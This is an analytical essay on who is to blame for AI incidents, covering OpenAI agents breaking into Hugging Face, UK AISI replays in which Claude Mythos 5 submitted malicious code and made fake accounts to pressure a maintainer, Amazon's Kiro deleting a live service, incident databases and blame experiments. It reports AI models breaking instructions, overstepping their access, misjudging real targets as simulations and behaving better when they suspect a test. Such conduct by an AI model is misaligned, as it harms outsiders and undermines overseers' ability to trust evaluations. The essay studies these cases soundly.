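Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices and far more text than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyze it. They could not rule out that it had misled them. They noticed that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. That bias would make the agents look better, so it is unlikely to explain the finding that the agents knowingly broke the rules.

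OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. A commenter on the LessWrong posting of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that this gave the company too much control for the work to be called independent. The researchers took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions other than the cuts they point out in the text.

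The limits on what the outside researchers could investigate matter more for assigning responsibility. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. Wijk and colleagues give June 26 as the official start, but nearly all of their transcripts date from July 7 or later. The agreed questions did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or its response to the incident. Outsiders therefore examined the models' part closely, while most of what is known about OpenAI's part comes from OpenAI. Its admissions are believable because they are embarrassing, and CrowdStrike, a security firm it hired, helped check its main findings, but OpenAI decided which of its mistakes to publish.

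### Replaying an incident

Transcripts cannot show what the models would have done with different instructions. Researchers can test this by running the same model through copies of the same situation many times, with and without one change, and comparing how often it misbehaves. This is a practical version of the but-for test. Nobody could do the same for Rafaela Vasquez's drive in Tempe by repeating it with and without a second operator.

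The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, did this after an incident of its own in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 test runs, 10 of which included unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the company's Claude Mythos 5 model was responsible for nine of those 10 runs, and AISI tested it in 43 runs overall. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no resulting harm.

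The testers' instructions initially seemed a better excuse here than at OpenAI. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled cyber safeguards, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that nobody had told the models to avoid the internet. Cyber Daily added that the testers had set up the tasks incorrectly, with no apparent solution, and had not seen a need to forbid social engineering. AISI was also unsure whether or when the agent realized its actions were real.

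A replay can help separate these explanations.

| Change in the replay | If the model behaves differently | If it behaves much the same |
|---|---|---|
| Add a limit missing from the original instructions | The gap in the instructions helped cause the behavior | The model tends to ignore such limits |
| Tell the model that the target is a real outsider | It had probably misunderstood the situation | A simple misunderstanding is a poor explanation |
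| Use another model | The first model's training probably matters | The situation may lead many models to misbehave |

In some replays, AISI's researchers told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, but this did not lower the rate of attacks (UK AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, 2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. It also often decided that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for this. Other companies' models behaved similarly, but the problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5. These results make it hard to blame the original attack only on what the testers failed to tell the model.

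The replays are limited because their targets were simulated. A model that rejected the idea that it was attacking a real person was therefore correct, even if its reasons were bad. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested, so their better behavior may not carry over to real situations. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior as evidence of misalignment even when a model states that it is in a simulation. The original incident supports this advice, since Mythos 5 had reasoned the same way about real people.

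OpenAI's experiment with its public coding tool was also a kind of replay, and changing the instructions and software seemed to make an enormous difference. This does not contradict AISI's result, because AISI added a fact about the target, whereas OpenAI told a model to stay within bounds and changed the software around it. OpenAI made both changes together, so its result doesn't show which one worked. OpenAI also did not say which model it had tested. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was probably unavailable, since OpenAI shut it down in July and barred even its own researchers from using it. That was a sensible precaution, but it prevents anyone from replaying the attack with that model.

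### Amazon's Kiro outage

Amazon gave the opposite explanation for the outage in which its coding agent Kiro deleted a live service. It blamed "user error", citing an engineer's broad permissions. Amazon has a reasonable case, because Kiro could not have deleted the service with narrower permissions, and a person with the same access could have made the same mistake. But the permissions don't explain why Kiro dealt with a defect by deleting a system that customers were using. They also don't explain why no second person had to approve the change, an objection Medsker and Virmani raised.

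There is less evidence of misalignment here than in the Hugging Face case. No transcript of Kiro's work appears to be public, and nobody has shown that it broke an instruction. Amazon's explanation, "user error", is incomplete, but no public evidence shows that it is wrong. Amazon could test it by giving Kiro the same defect a few hundred times in a copy of the system, with the same permissions, and counting how often it deletes the service. Frequent deletions would make "user error" a poor summary, even though the permissions were a mistake, while very few would support Amazon's explanation.

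### Why the company and the models can both be at fault

AISI defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given. By that definition, the models that attacked Hugging Face were misaligned. The definition doesn't require malicious intent, so it applies even if Newport is right that language models cannot have any. A model that breaks into someone else's servers to do better on a test is dangerous whether or not it intends harm.

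This finding doesn't reduce OpenAI's responsibility, because the attack needed both a model that would leave its task and an environment that let it out. If the agents had kept to their assigned target, even a badly secured test would probably have ended without an intrusion. The same agents might also never have reached Hugging Face if OpenAI had stopped the tests after the June 27 alert and fixed the problem.

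The models' part in causing the attack also traces back to people. As Porter and colleagues argue, present AI systems cannot bear moral blame, and California bars defendants from using an AI's autonomy as a defense. OpenAI trained these models, rewarded some of the behaviors that led to the attack and decided where to run the models. "The model was misaligned" therefore describes a defect in something OpenAI made. The defect would excuse the company only if nobody there could reasonably have found or contained it, which is hard to argue given the alerts in June and July.

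Each explanation also implies a different repair. If OpenAI had accepted only Cools's account, it might have secured its test environment and kept a model that looks for ways out. If it had blamed only the models, it might have retrained them and continued to overlook alerts. Its published plan includes stronger isolation, changes to training and round-the-clock monitoring. Staff now have 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert is a false alarm, and if they can't, the company expects them to pause the work. Under that rule, the responders who found the message board on June 27 would probably have had to stop the run.

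## AI incident databases as evidence of risk

OpenAI's transcripts gave outside researchers a close view of one incident, but for most harms involving AI, the public has only news stories. People who want to know which harms are common therefore turn to databases that collect those stories. Several recent reports on AI risk cite counts from the AI Incident Database or the OECD's automated incident monitor. In both, an account of who caused a harm passes from a reporter to an editor or a language model and then to an analyst, and any of them can introduce an error.

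### From a news story to an entry

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a link to a story. An editor saves the story as a "report" and checks whether the database already covers the event. If it doesn't, the editor creates a numbered incident with a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, and lists of who built the system, who used it and whom it harmed. Later stories about the same event, including lawsuits and regulators' findings, should go under the same number.

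In the October 2026 version of their guide, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal link between the two, harm or a near miss, and adequate evidence. Editors use the but-for test to establish the causal link, so the system need not be the only cause or even the main one. Atherton and McGregor warn that "implicated" does not mean that the system was solely responsible, that its developer broke the law or that anyone has proved a technical defect.

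Editors record allegations without judging them, so they apply the but-for test to the event as their sources describe it. If police wrongly believe that nobody was driving a car when it crashed, the crash passes the test, because by their account it could not have happened without automation. It fails only if someone repeats the test with better evidence.

The guide is harder to apply to robotaxis. Atherton and McGregor list a collision involving an automated driving system as an ordinary example of an incident. But a driver who hits the back of a robotaxi waiting at a red light would probably have hit any other car there. An editor applying the but-for test would therefore leave the crash out, even though it fits the example.

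The rule for near misses is clearer. An event counts if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. The database can therefore include some cases in which a person prevented an accident, which accident records miss, but only if a journalist hears about them.

Under their rules, editors should also revise an entry when later reporting undermines a central claim, and they may reclassify or remove it if the claim that AI was involved no longer has support. This works only if someone notices the new evidence, as the outdated entry on the Tesla crash in Spring, Texas, shows.

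### How companies respond

Richards and colleagues analyzed a March 2025 copy of the database, which contained 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. They grouped the incidents by who built the system, who deployed it and who was harmed. In one group of 174 incidents, a big technology company both built and deployed the system, and its users were among those harmed. Tesla crashes accounted for 41 of these.

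The 41 entries do not show how many crashes Tesla's software caused, or even how many it was suspected of causing. Federal regulators began their review of Autopilot with 956 alleged crashes. An entry can also cover more than one event, as does the AI Incident Database's "A Collection of Tesla Autopilot-Involved Crashes", which has 22 reports attached.

The database's editors had hoped that companies would explain their own failures, and in 2023 they began to tag official responses. Richards and colleagues found 163 tagged reports across 48 incidents, but only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. Microsoft, for example, published a blog post after its chatbot Tay began writing racist messages, and a security-robot company issued a report after one of its machines hit a 16-month-old boy. In these statements, the companies promised improvement but did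 not explain what they had learned or what they would change.

More often, a spokesperson gave the company's account in answer to a journalist or regulator, frequently blaming a user or another company. When critics accused Sports Illustrated of publishing articles under the names of fake, AI-generated authors, its publisher said that an outside supplier had provided the articles and given assurances that humans wrote them. An algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, and the developer's spokesperson said that customers could tailor the model to their own practice.

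Both statements may assign blame correctly. The supplier may have misled the publisher, and a hospital can set up a good model badly. But readers could not check either explanation, and the database will keep the company's version alongside its critics'.

Journalists did not always accept the usual explanation that the driver was at fault. After a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car in California, one writer asked why Tesla could sell a system it admitted was unfinished. Richards and colleagues describe crashes into emergency vehicles as an exception to Elish's pattern but don't measure how common the exception is.

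The researchers also decline to draw conclusions about AI harms in general, because news outlets prefer surprising or controversial events, only a small fraction of reported events reach the database, and nearly all the stories are in English. A few people submit hundreds of reports each. One of them said they stopped looking for stories about an incident when new articles added nothing interesting or time ran out. The number of reports on an incident, which ranges from 1 to 58, is therefore a poor measure of how much attention it received.

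### Sorting incidents by machine

The OECD collects AI incidents without human editors. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service first processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related groups into incidents (harm occurred), hazards (harm could plausibly occur), and unrelated events. They also classify each article separately, and the group takes the most common label. Another model writes a title and summary from three articles, chosen mainly by the ranking of the outlets that published them.

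The OECD's system writes the summary only once, when the event enters the monitor, and adds new articles for four days. The OECD acknowledges that later articles will likely become a separate event, and that it does not verify the news reports. This schedule suits tracking news in real time, but not correcting blame. Six months passed before the NTSB contradicted police claims about the Spring crash. An article about that finding would probably have created a second event in the OECD's monitor and left the first summary unchanged.

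Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) use a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database for their AI Incident Tracker. One label records whether AI, a human or something else is "presented as the main cause". On the AI Incident Database's page for these labels, the model chose AI for 699 entries, a human for 281 and "other" for 8, so AI's share is about 71 percent. Even if the model classified every report correctly, this would be the share of incidents that the reports blame on AI, which may differ from the share that AI caused.

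The model's output also shows very little uncertainty, as did another model's output on California's crash reports. According to the AI Incident Database, people who classified 100 entries in an earlier project marked the incident's intent as "unclear" 24 times. MIT's model put only 12 of 988 entries in the "other" category for intent. The two projects covered different entries and used different definitions, but the facts are unlikely to have been so much clearer in MIT's set.

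The only detailed test of the MIT labels covered just 10 incidents. For the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two people with backgrounds in AI research classified the incidents separately, then discussed their disagreements and settled on final answers. The update compared those final answers with the output of eight language models. The two people's first answers on the severity of harm scored only 0.31 on a version of kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance.

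Every model matched the final answers on causes more often than the two people had originally matched each other. This is limited reassurance, because the score combined three questions: who caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after the system's release. The last question is easy, since about 97 percent of the database's labeled entries fall after release. The comparison also somewhat favors the models, because an answer two people reached after discussion is usually easier to match than one person's first impression.

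The reviewers had to ignore anything they knew beyond the news reports. A reviewer who knew the NTSB's findings on the Spring crash, for example, would have had to disregard them. The test can therefore show whether a model reads a story as an expert would, but not whether the story blames the right party.

That crash also shows that a broad label can be right when a more detailed one is wrong. The model classified the main cause as human, which agrees with the NTSB. But it put the crash under "overreliance and unsafe use", a category for people who trust AI too much, even though the driver was using neither Autopilot nor cruise control.

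These labels can also change without any new incidents. When models classified the same incident repeatedly in the MIT test, the most consistent model gave the same answer 94 percent of the time and the least consistent 69 percent. The researchers plan to reclassify the whole database with a new model and revised instructions. They have not yet compared any of the labels with later official findings.

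### Two databases record the Minab strike

The missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 shows how these procedures handle a disputed case. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* has a cautious title, which describes a "purportedly" AI-enabled system as "reportedly implicated". The OECD's monitor has at least four entries on the same strike: *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026) and *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack*.

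| Entry | System named | Described role of AI | Deaths given | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Maven, reportedly with Claude | Part of the campaign's targeting process | At least 150 | Main cause: AI |
| OECD, March 13 | Maven | Its recommendations contributed to the attack | Over 175 | Incident |
| OECD, March 18 | Reportedly Claude | It "caused a fatal targeting error" | 165 to 180 | Hazard |
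| OECD, April 14 | Maven | It generated strike options that the military used | No figure | Incident |
| OECD, on Claude | Claude | It was reportedly involved | About 120 children | Incident |

The entry in the AI Incident Database cites The Washington Post's report on the target list and Baker's essay on why AI got the blame. The human editor's description mentions the possible use of outdated data. But MIT's model labeled AI as the main cause and classified the incident as a "lack of capability or robustness", meaning an AI system failed to work reliably. Nobody has shown publicly that Maven or Claude malfunctioned in this case. An analyst who counted only the labels would miss both the editor's caution and Baker's argument.

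The title and summary of the OECD's March 18 entry describe an AI error that killed civilians, but the entry is labeled a "hazard", and the explanation given for the label is that no direct harm had occurred. This contradiction could have arisen from differences among the six articles attached to the entry. All six were in Italian, and most were about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Models classified three as hazards, two as background information and one, from the outlet TPI, as an incident. Only the TPI article's classification mentioned a fatal targeting error. The entry was given the most common label, but its title and summary still included the claim that Claude had caused the deaths.

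A fifth entry, the OECD's *AI-Driven Targeting in Iran Leads to Civilian Harm and Raises Global Concerns* (2026), covers the wider bombing campaign. Its summary attributes strikes on civilian sites partly to "algorithmic errors." The AI Incident Database also allows separate entries for a campaign and for one event within it, but its editors are supposed to make the boundaries clear and link the two.

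Duplicates skew the OECD monitor's counts toward long-running stories. A story that ends within four days will usually produce one entry, but one that continues for months can produce several. Disputes over blame help keep stories in the news, so the monitor probably counts contested cases more often than simple ones. Adding up the deaths in these entries would also count the same children several times.

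### Six mechanisms instead of one label

Mia Hoffmann of CSET classifies incidents by how the harm occurred. She derived six mechanisms from more than 200 incidents and tested them on a random sample of 200 from the AI Incident Database.

| Mechanism | How the harm happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Developers build a system to do harm | Apps that create fake nude images of real people |
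| Misuse | Users do harm that the developers did not intend | Forum users imitate celebrities' voices to spread hate |
| Attack | An outsider exploits a weakness in the system | Hackers trick chatbots into helping them write malware |
| AI failure | The system makes errors, breaks down or is biased | An Arkansas program miscalculates disabled people's care hours |
| Failure of human oversight | People supervising the system miss or accept its errors | Reviewers wrongly confirm accusations of cheating |
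| Integration harm | The system works as intended but does not suit its setting | Starbucks' scheduling software gives workers unpredictable hours |

The cheating case shows why this can be more useful than choosing between "human" and "AI". A testing company used voice recognition to find people who had taken English tests on behalf of immigrants to the United Kingdom. Over three years, the software flagged 97 percent of the recordings as suspicious. Two employees had to agree before the company invalidated a result, yet they agreed on more than half of the flagged tests. The government then canceled visas and began deportations.

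The software, the reviewers and the government all contributed, so either label alone would be incomplete. "Failure of human oversight" directs attention to the review process. Two reviewers might each find a single flag plausible, but a manager who saw that nearly every test had failed would have had good reason to distrust the software.

Several mechanisms can apply to one incident. Hoffmann cites driver-assistance crashes as examples of both AI failure and failed oversight, which fits the NTSB's findings on cases such as the Culver City crash. Minab could also fall under several mechanisms. Hoffmann treats military targeting systems as harm by design because they are meant to hurt an enemy, but adds that they can also fail and do excessive harm. If the reviewers were checking Maven's output, their failure to notice a school would come under human oversight, though not if the error came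 entirely from an older target list.

In the random sample, Hoffmann linked 89 incidents to AI failure. In another 48, the available information did not show whether someone had misused an ordinary model or built a harmful one. Labeling each incident as human or AI would hide that uncertainty, since a person is responsible either way. The distinction matters because preventing misuse requires different measures from stopping developers who intend harm.

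The choice of categories can also change the apparent importance of machine error. In Hoffmann's sample, AI failure played a part in about 45 percent of incidents. In the MIT labels, AI was the main cause in 71 percent, while "lack of capability or robustness" applied to only about 26 percent. These figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different sets of entries and measure different things. But a writer could use the same database to support the claim that AI causes most incidents or the claim that it causes only a minority.

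More precise categories cannot correct a mistaken account of an incident. Someone carefully classifying the Spring crash from early coverage might have wrongly called it a failure of human oversight. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that the aviation industry has its own detailed scheme, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System. Aviation investigators can apply such a scheme to flight data and interviews, but Hoffmann had mostly news stories, which she acknowledges overrepresent events that attract attention.

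### Correcting a recorded share

An analyst who knew how often blame was misplaced in a database's entries could correct the total with simple algebra. Suppose that each event has one main cause, either a machine or a person. Let *p* be the true share of events caused by machines, and *q* the share that the database records as machine-caused. Let *s* be the chance that the database records a machine-caused event correctly, and *f* the chance that it records a human-caused event as machine-caused.

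The recorded share includes the machine-caused events that the database gets right and the human-caused events that it gets wrong:

q = sp + f(1 − p)

Solving for the true share gives:

p = (q − f)/(s − f)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With invented values of 0.40 for *q*, 0.80 for *s* and 0.20 for *f*, the true share is 0.20/0.60, or about 0.33. In a database of 1,000 events, machines would have caused about 333. The database would correctly record 267 of those as machine-caused and wrongly record 133 of the 667 human-caused events the same way, for a total of 400.

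The result can change greatly with the error rates, even though the recorded share stays at 0.40:

| *s* (machine-caused events recorded correctly) | *f* (human-caused events blamed on machines) | *p* (true machine-caused share) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.78 |

In the second row, reporters and coders blame machines for human errors more often, and the true share falls to a third of its previous value. In the last row, they miss half of the machine-caused events, perhaps because companies successfully blame their users, and the true share is almost twice the recorded one. If *f* were above 0.40 while *s* stayed at 0.80, the formula would give a negative share, so the assumed error rates could not both be right.

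Nobody appears to have measured *s* or *f* for any AI incident database. The MIT test doesn't provide them, because it compares models with people who read the same stories. To estimate *f*, auditors would need to take a random sample of events that people caused, according to independent evidence, and check how each one is recorded in the database. If the true value were about 0.20, they would need roughly 250 such events to estimate it to within 5 percentage points.

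Assuming a single main cause is also a problem, because an auditor would need a rule for cases like the Tempe crash before calculating anything. The error rates probably also differ by subject. A reporter may be quick to suspect the software in a Tesla crash but has no reason to think that a deepfake scam began without a person, so a correction based on scams would be wrong for cars.

Even with perfectly accurate values, the formula would correct blame only for events already in the database, and it could not show how many harms journalists never reported.

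### What the counts can support

The 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, reported that documented incidents continued to rise, with 362 in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 for 2024 (Stanford HAI, 2026). Its web summary, *Responsible AI* (2026), gives the same figure in its first main finding. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* added that the OECD's monthly count had reached 435 at the start of 2026, and linked the growth to wider use of AI. The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that the 2026 World Disasters Report and Time magazine have used results from its tracker.

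Blaming AI for human errors probably does not by itself explain the 55 percent rise in entries in the AI Incident Database from 2024 to 2025. If the same share of entries wrongly blamed AI in both years, removing them would leave the rise at 55 percent. Removing them would eliminate the rise only if they made up at least 129 of the 362 entries for 2025, or 36 percent, even if there were none in 2024.

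Incidents may have risen because AI became more dangerous, because more people used it, or because journalists and editors looked harder. In CSET's 2025 report, Hoffmann suggested that the surge meant current ways of preventing harm might be falling short. But if the number of uses had doubled while incidents rose by 55 percent, the rate per use would have fallen by more than a fifth. The databases do not record how much people use AI, so researchers cannot use them to distinguish a higher rate of harm from greater use.

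The totals also depend on how incidents are collected. In *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) attributed a drop in reports in 2022 to limited data collection, and concluded that nobody could extrapolate the total number of incidents from the database. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) counted 109 new entries from February through April 2026, but noted that not all described events from those months. In *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, Our World in Data warns that the figures for past years keep changing.

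*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses the OECD's data more modestly. It divides the articles into 14 themes, such as privacy and cyberattacks, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. These shares can show what journalists are writing about, even if some articles blame the wrong party, but they cannot show which harms are becoming more common.

Trends in blame need even more caution. The MIT AI Risk Repository found that the share of incidents attributed to humans rose every year from 2021 to 2025. This does not mean that AI systems became more reliable, because image, voice and video generators now account for about half of the reported incidents, and many of those involve people using AI to deceive or harass others. The researchers call such trends indicative and recommend further analysis.

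The recorded machine-caused share can rise even when the true share falls. Suppose the recorded share rises from 0.40 to 0.50 while *s* stays at 0.80, but *f* rises from 0.20 to 0.40 because journalists become more suspicious of AI. The true share would have fallen from 0.33 to 0.25.

Comparisons are safer when the same error rates apply to both groups, because the recorded difference between them is then the true difference multiplied by (*s* − *f*). With *s* at 0.80 and *f* at 0.20, a true difference of 20 percentage points would appear as 12. An analyst could trust which group had the larger share, but not the size of the gap. This would not justify ranking companies by their number of entries. Atherton and McGregor warn against using counts as safety rates without a measure of how much people use each system, and reporters may also be quicker to suspect a famous company's products.

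The databases are most useful for finding cases that others can verify. In Arkansas, a lawsuit forced a state agency and its software supplier to inspect the software that set disabled people's care hours. They found errors affecting more than 19 percent of the people in the care program. That finding does not depend on how accurate the rest of the database is.

A small group of cases can also support a conclusion despite some errors. CSET's report counts at least 11 incidents in which faulty facial recognition led to a wrongful arrest. Even if later evidence contradicted half of them, the remaining five or six would justify requiring police to find other evidence before arresting someone. They would not show how often a facial recognition search leads police to the wrong person.

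## Experiments on whom people blame

Researchers have tested whether people lean toward blaming humans or machines even when they know what happened. In most experiments, participants read a short invented story about an accident and rate how much the people and machines in it deserve blame. The researchers change one detail for some participants, such as whether the driver is a person or a computer, and compare the ratings.

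### When a person and a machine both fail

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) wrote stories about cars with two drivers. The main driver steers, while the second driver watches and steps in if the main driver makes a mistake. Either can be a person or a machine, and a car with a machine as the main driver works much like a Tesla on Autopilot. In one story, the main driver heads toward a pedestrian and the second driver does nothing. In another, the main driver is on a safe course until the second driver swerves into a pedestrian. Participants recruited online in the United States rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver deserved blame and how much each had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

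When only the second driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver heavily, and about equally whether it was a person or a machine. When both drivers failed, people blamed the person about 17 points more than the machine. This happened in both the first study (786 participants) and the second (382). *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, gives the first study's average ratings for crashes in which both drivers failed.

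| Main driver | Second driver | Blame for main driver | Blame for second driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 74 | 74 |
| Person | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Person | 57 | 73 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

People received about as much blame when paired with a machine as when paired with another person. A machine received 11 to 15 points less blame when paired with a person than with another machine. These results only partly fit Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, because the machine was blamed less but the person was not blamed much more.

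All five studies in the 2020 paper found a gap in the same direction, but its size varied. It was 3.6 points when the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, 10.7 points in a study of 375 people, and only 2.6 points in the largest study, which had 2,000 people.

### Why a later study found the opposite

In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers. They ran two studies, with 198 and 317 participants. Each participant read five or six stories in which a single driver made a mistake and crashed. Some groups read about a human driver, and others read the same stories about an automated car.

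The extra blame for machines was fairly small, roughly a quarter to a third of a standard deviation, judging from the published test statistics. The difficulty of the situation mattered more. In the second study, the average blame per story was 73 out of 100 for mistakes in simple situations, 61 in unfamiliar ones and 47 in complicated ones.

The number of drivers is the most obvious difference between the two sets of experiments, but it can't fully explain their conflicting results. Awad and colleagues found that machines received less blame than people when the two shared a failure, whereas the later stories had only one driver. They also tested cars with one driver, however, and the gap disappeared without reversing. When that driver failed to avoid a pedestrian, people gave a human driver 75.7 points and a machine 75.6.

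The questions participants were asked may explain more of the difference in results. In the 2020 experiments, people who read about a fully automated car also rated its passenger, and people who read about an ordinary car also rated the car or its maker. Franklin and colleagues asked only about the driver, so someone who was angry at the company behind an automated car could not rate the company separately and may have added that anger to the machine's rating. The stories also differed, so this remains a guess until someone tests both sets of questions on the same stories.

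Franklin and colleagues considered whether people blamed machines more because they expected machines to drive better. Their participants thought machines were more likely to make a mistake, but the researchers could not rule out that people hold machines to a higher standard even while considering them worse drivers. People who trusted automated cars more blamed them more, but trust accounted for less than 3 percent of the variation in blame.

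### Handing control to a person

Many real systems hand control to a person when they reach their limits, as the autopilot did on Air France 447. In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery tested how potential American jurors judge the person who receives such a handoff. In the first study, 30 people read 16 reports of crashes in which an AI had told the driver to take over. They answered "Who is at fault?" on a scale from 0 (definitely the driver) to 100 (definitely the AI).

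The average answer was 12.5, and the average for every crash was below 28. The result hardly changed when the other end of the scale was the AI's developers (12.5) or the company that created it (15.4). Avery calls this "fumble bias," in which people assign most of the fault to the person who receives a handoff from a machine, even when the handoff left that person little chance of meeting any reasonable standard of care.

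That description fits some of the stories better than others. In some, the driver had only moments to react after a long period without driving. In others, the driver had been in control for half an hour or more, so blaming the driver seems reasonable. People placed most of the fault on the driver in both kinds of story. This suggests a bias in the first kind, but the overall average of 12.5 does not measure the size of that bias.

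In another version, 35 people answered separate questions about one crash, including who had caused it, who deserved blame and who should be legally liable. Their answers were very similar across questions, which may help explain why readers take a finding about cause as a verdict on blame. But a sample of 35 is too small to rule out modest differences.

The driver may also have received more blame for being the last to have control. Avery tested this with a story about bail. In it, a judge set bail of $40,000 for a young Black man when $5,000 would have been more usual, and the man spent a long time in jail before the charges were dropped. Auditors later suspected racial bias. Half of the 130 participants read that the judge had followed a recommendation from an AI, and the other half read that the recommendation came from a human expert.

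On a scale from 0 (definitely the judge) to 100 (definitely the adviser), the average rating of who was at fault was 37.6 when the adviser was an AI and 46.8 when it was a person. Participants therefore put more of the fault on the judge when the adviser was an AI, by about 0.4 standard deviations. This effect is much weaker than the one in the car stories. Avery did not test a car that one person hands over to another, so nobody knows how much of the driver's large share of the blame came from the machine's involvement and how much from being the last to control the car.

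Avery's explanation is that people look for someone who could have done something morally wrong. Participants rated the judge's moral capacity for the task at 63 out of 100, the human expert's at 50 and the AI's at 18, and they tended to assign more fault to those they rated higher. The explanation is plausible, but the correlation doesn't establish that seeing more moral capacity in someone caused participants to assign them more fault. Avery also reports that teaching people about handoffs might partly correct the bias, though this needs more research.

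Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested more directly whether people take a driver's abilities into account. Their 250 participants read about a car that had driven itself successfully for a long time, then met a situation it could not handle and prompted the driver to take over at once. The driver did not, and the car crashed. In different versions, the driver had been paying attention, using the entertainment system, or daydreaming.

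Participants understood that distraction makes it harder to take over. They rated distracted drivers about 31 points less aware of the situation on a 100-point scale, and also less able to avoid the crash. Yet they held distracted drivers about 10 points more responsible than attentive ones. Their ratings of a driver's ability had no detectable effect on how responsible they held that driver. They rated the car 65 points less responsible than the driver, and the manufacturer 56 points less. They rated each party separately, so they could have given all of them high scores.

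Participants blamed a driver whose mind wandered about as much as one who chose to read the news on the car's screen. The driver who chose to read can be held responsible for becoming unable to react, but that argument is weaker for the driver whose mind wandered.

### Adding the developer to the list

Most of these car experiments offered a choice between a driver and a machine or its maker. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, asked separately about an AI, its developer and the organization using it. In three studies with 1,153 participants in total, an AI either rejected a job applicant or classified an emergency-room patient as non-critical. The researchers varied whether the AI gave a reason, whether the reason was discriminatory, and, in the medical scenarios, whether the patient died.

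An ordinary explanation from the AI had little effect on how much people blamed anyone. A discriminatory explanation increased blame most for the developer, accounting for roughly 6 to 17 percent of the variation in developer blame across the three studies. A patient's death mainly increased blame for the hospital. Lima and colleagues suggest that people blame each party for what it controls, since developers design the system's reasoning and users decide where to apply it.

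Blame for the AI depended much more on whether participants thought a machine could be blamed. Some wrote that "blame cannot be assigned to software" and gave the AI almost none. Others pointed to the AI's role in the decision and blamed it about as much as the people involved. The details of the stories alone accounted for only 3 percent of the variation in blame for the AI, but the details and the written comments together accounted for about 44 percent. The higher figure probably exaggerates the importance of people's attitudes, because participants wrote the comments to justify the ratings they had given.

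People who blamed the machine blamed the developer slightly more than other participants did. This suggests that blaming an AI does not necessarily excuse the company that made it, at least when participants rate each party separately.

### Who chose to commit the crime

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied deliberate wrongdoing through stories in which money disappears from hacked bank accounts. They varied whether the user ordered the hacking or only told an AI to make money, and then swapped the roles so that an AI instructed a person. Each study had between 50 and about 160 participants from the United Kingdom and the United States, who rated each party separately from 0 to 100.

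| Story | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| A person orders an AI to hack the accounts | 87 | 47 |
| A person tells an AI to make money, and it chooses to hack | 50 | 74 |
| An AI orders a person to hack the accounts | 87 | 57 |
| An AI tells a person to make money, and the person chooses to hack | 94 | 26 |

When one party chose the crime alone, that party received more blame, whether it was a person or an AI. When one ordered the crime and the other carried it out, the person received more blame in either role. A person who chose to hack received 20 points more blame than an AI that made the same choice. Carro and Lagnado think people see an AI as less free to refuse an order. However, giving the AI even more freedom made almost no difference. It received about as much blame when it decided on its own to seek power and stole money for that purpose as when a user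 had told it to make money.

The researchers then added a developer who had either skipped security tests or ignored their results. Participants considered the developer highly responsible, rating its blame at about 78 when it had ignored the results. Adding the developer reduced the user's blame but barely changed the ratings of the AI. In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI both built the models and gave them their instructions, so a story that mentions only "the user" and "the AI" would leave out OpenAI's role as developer.

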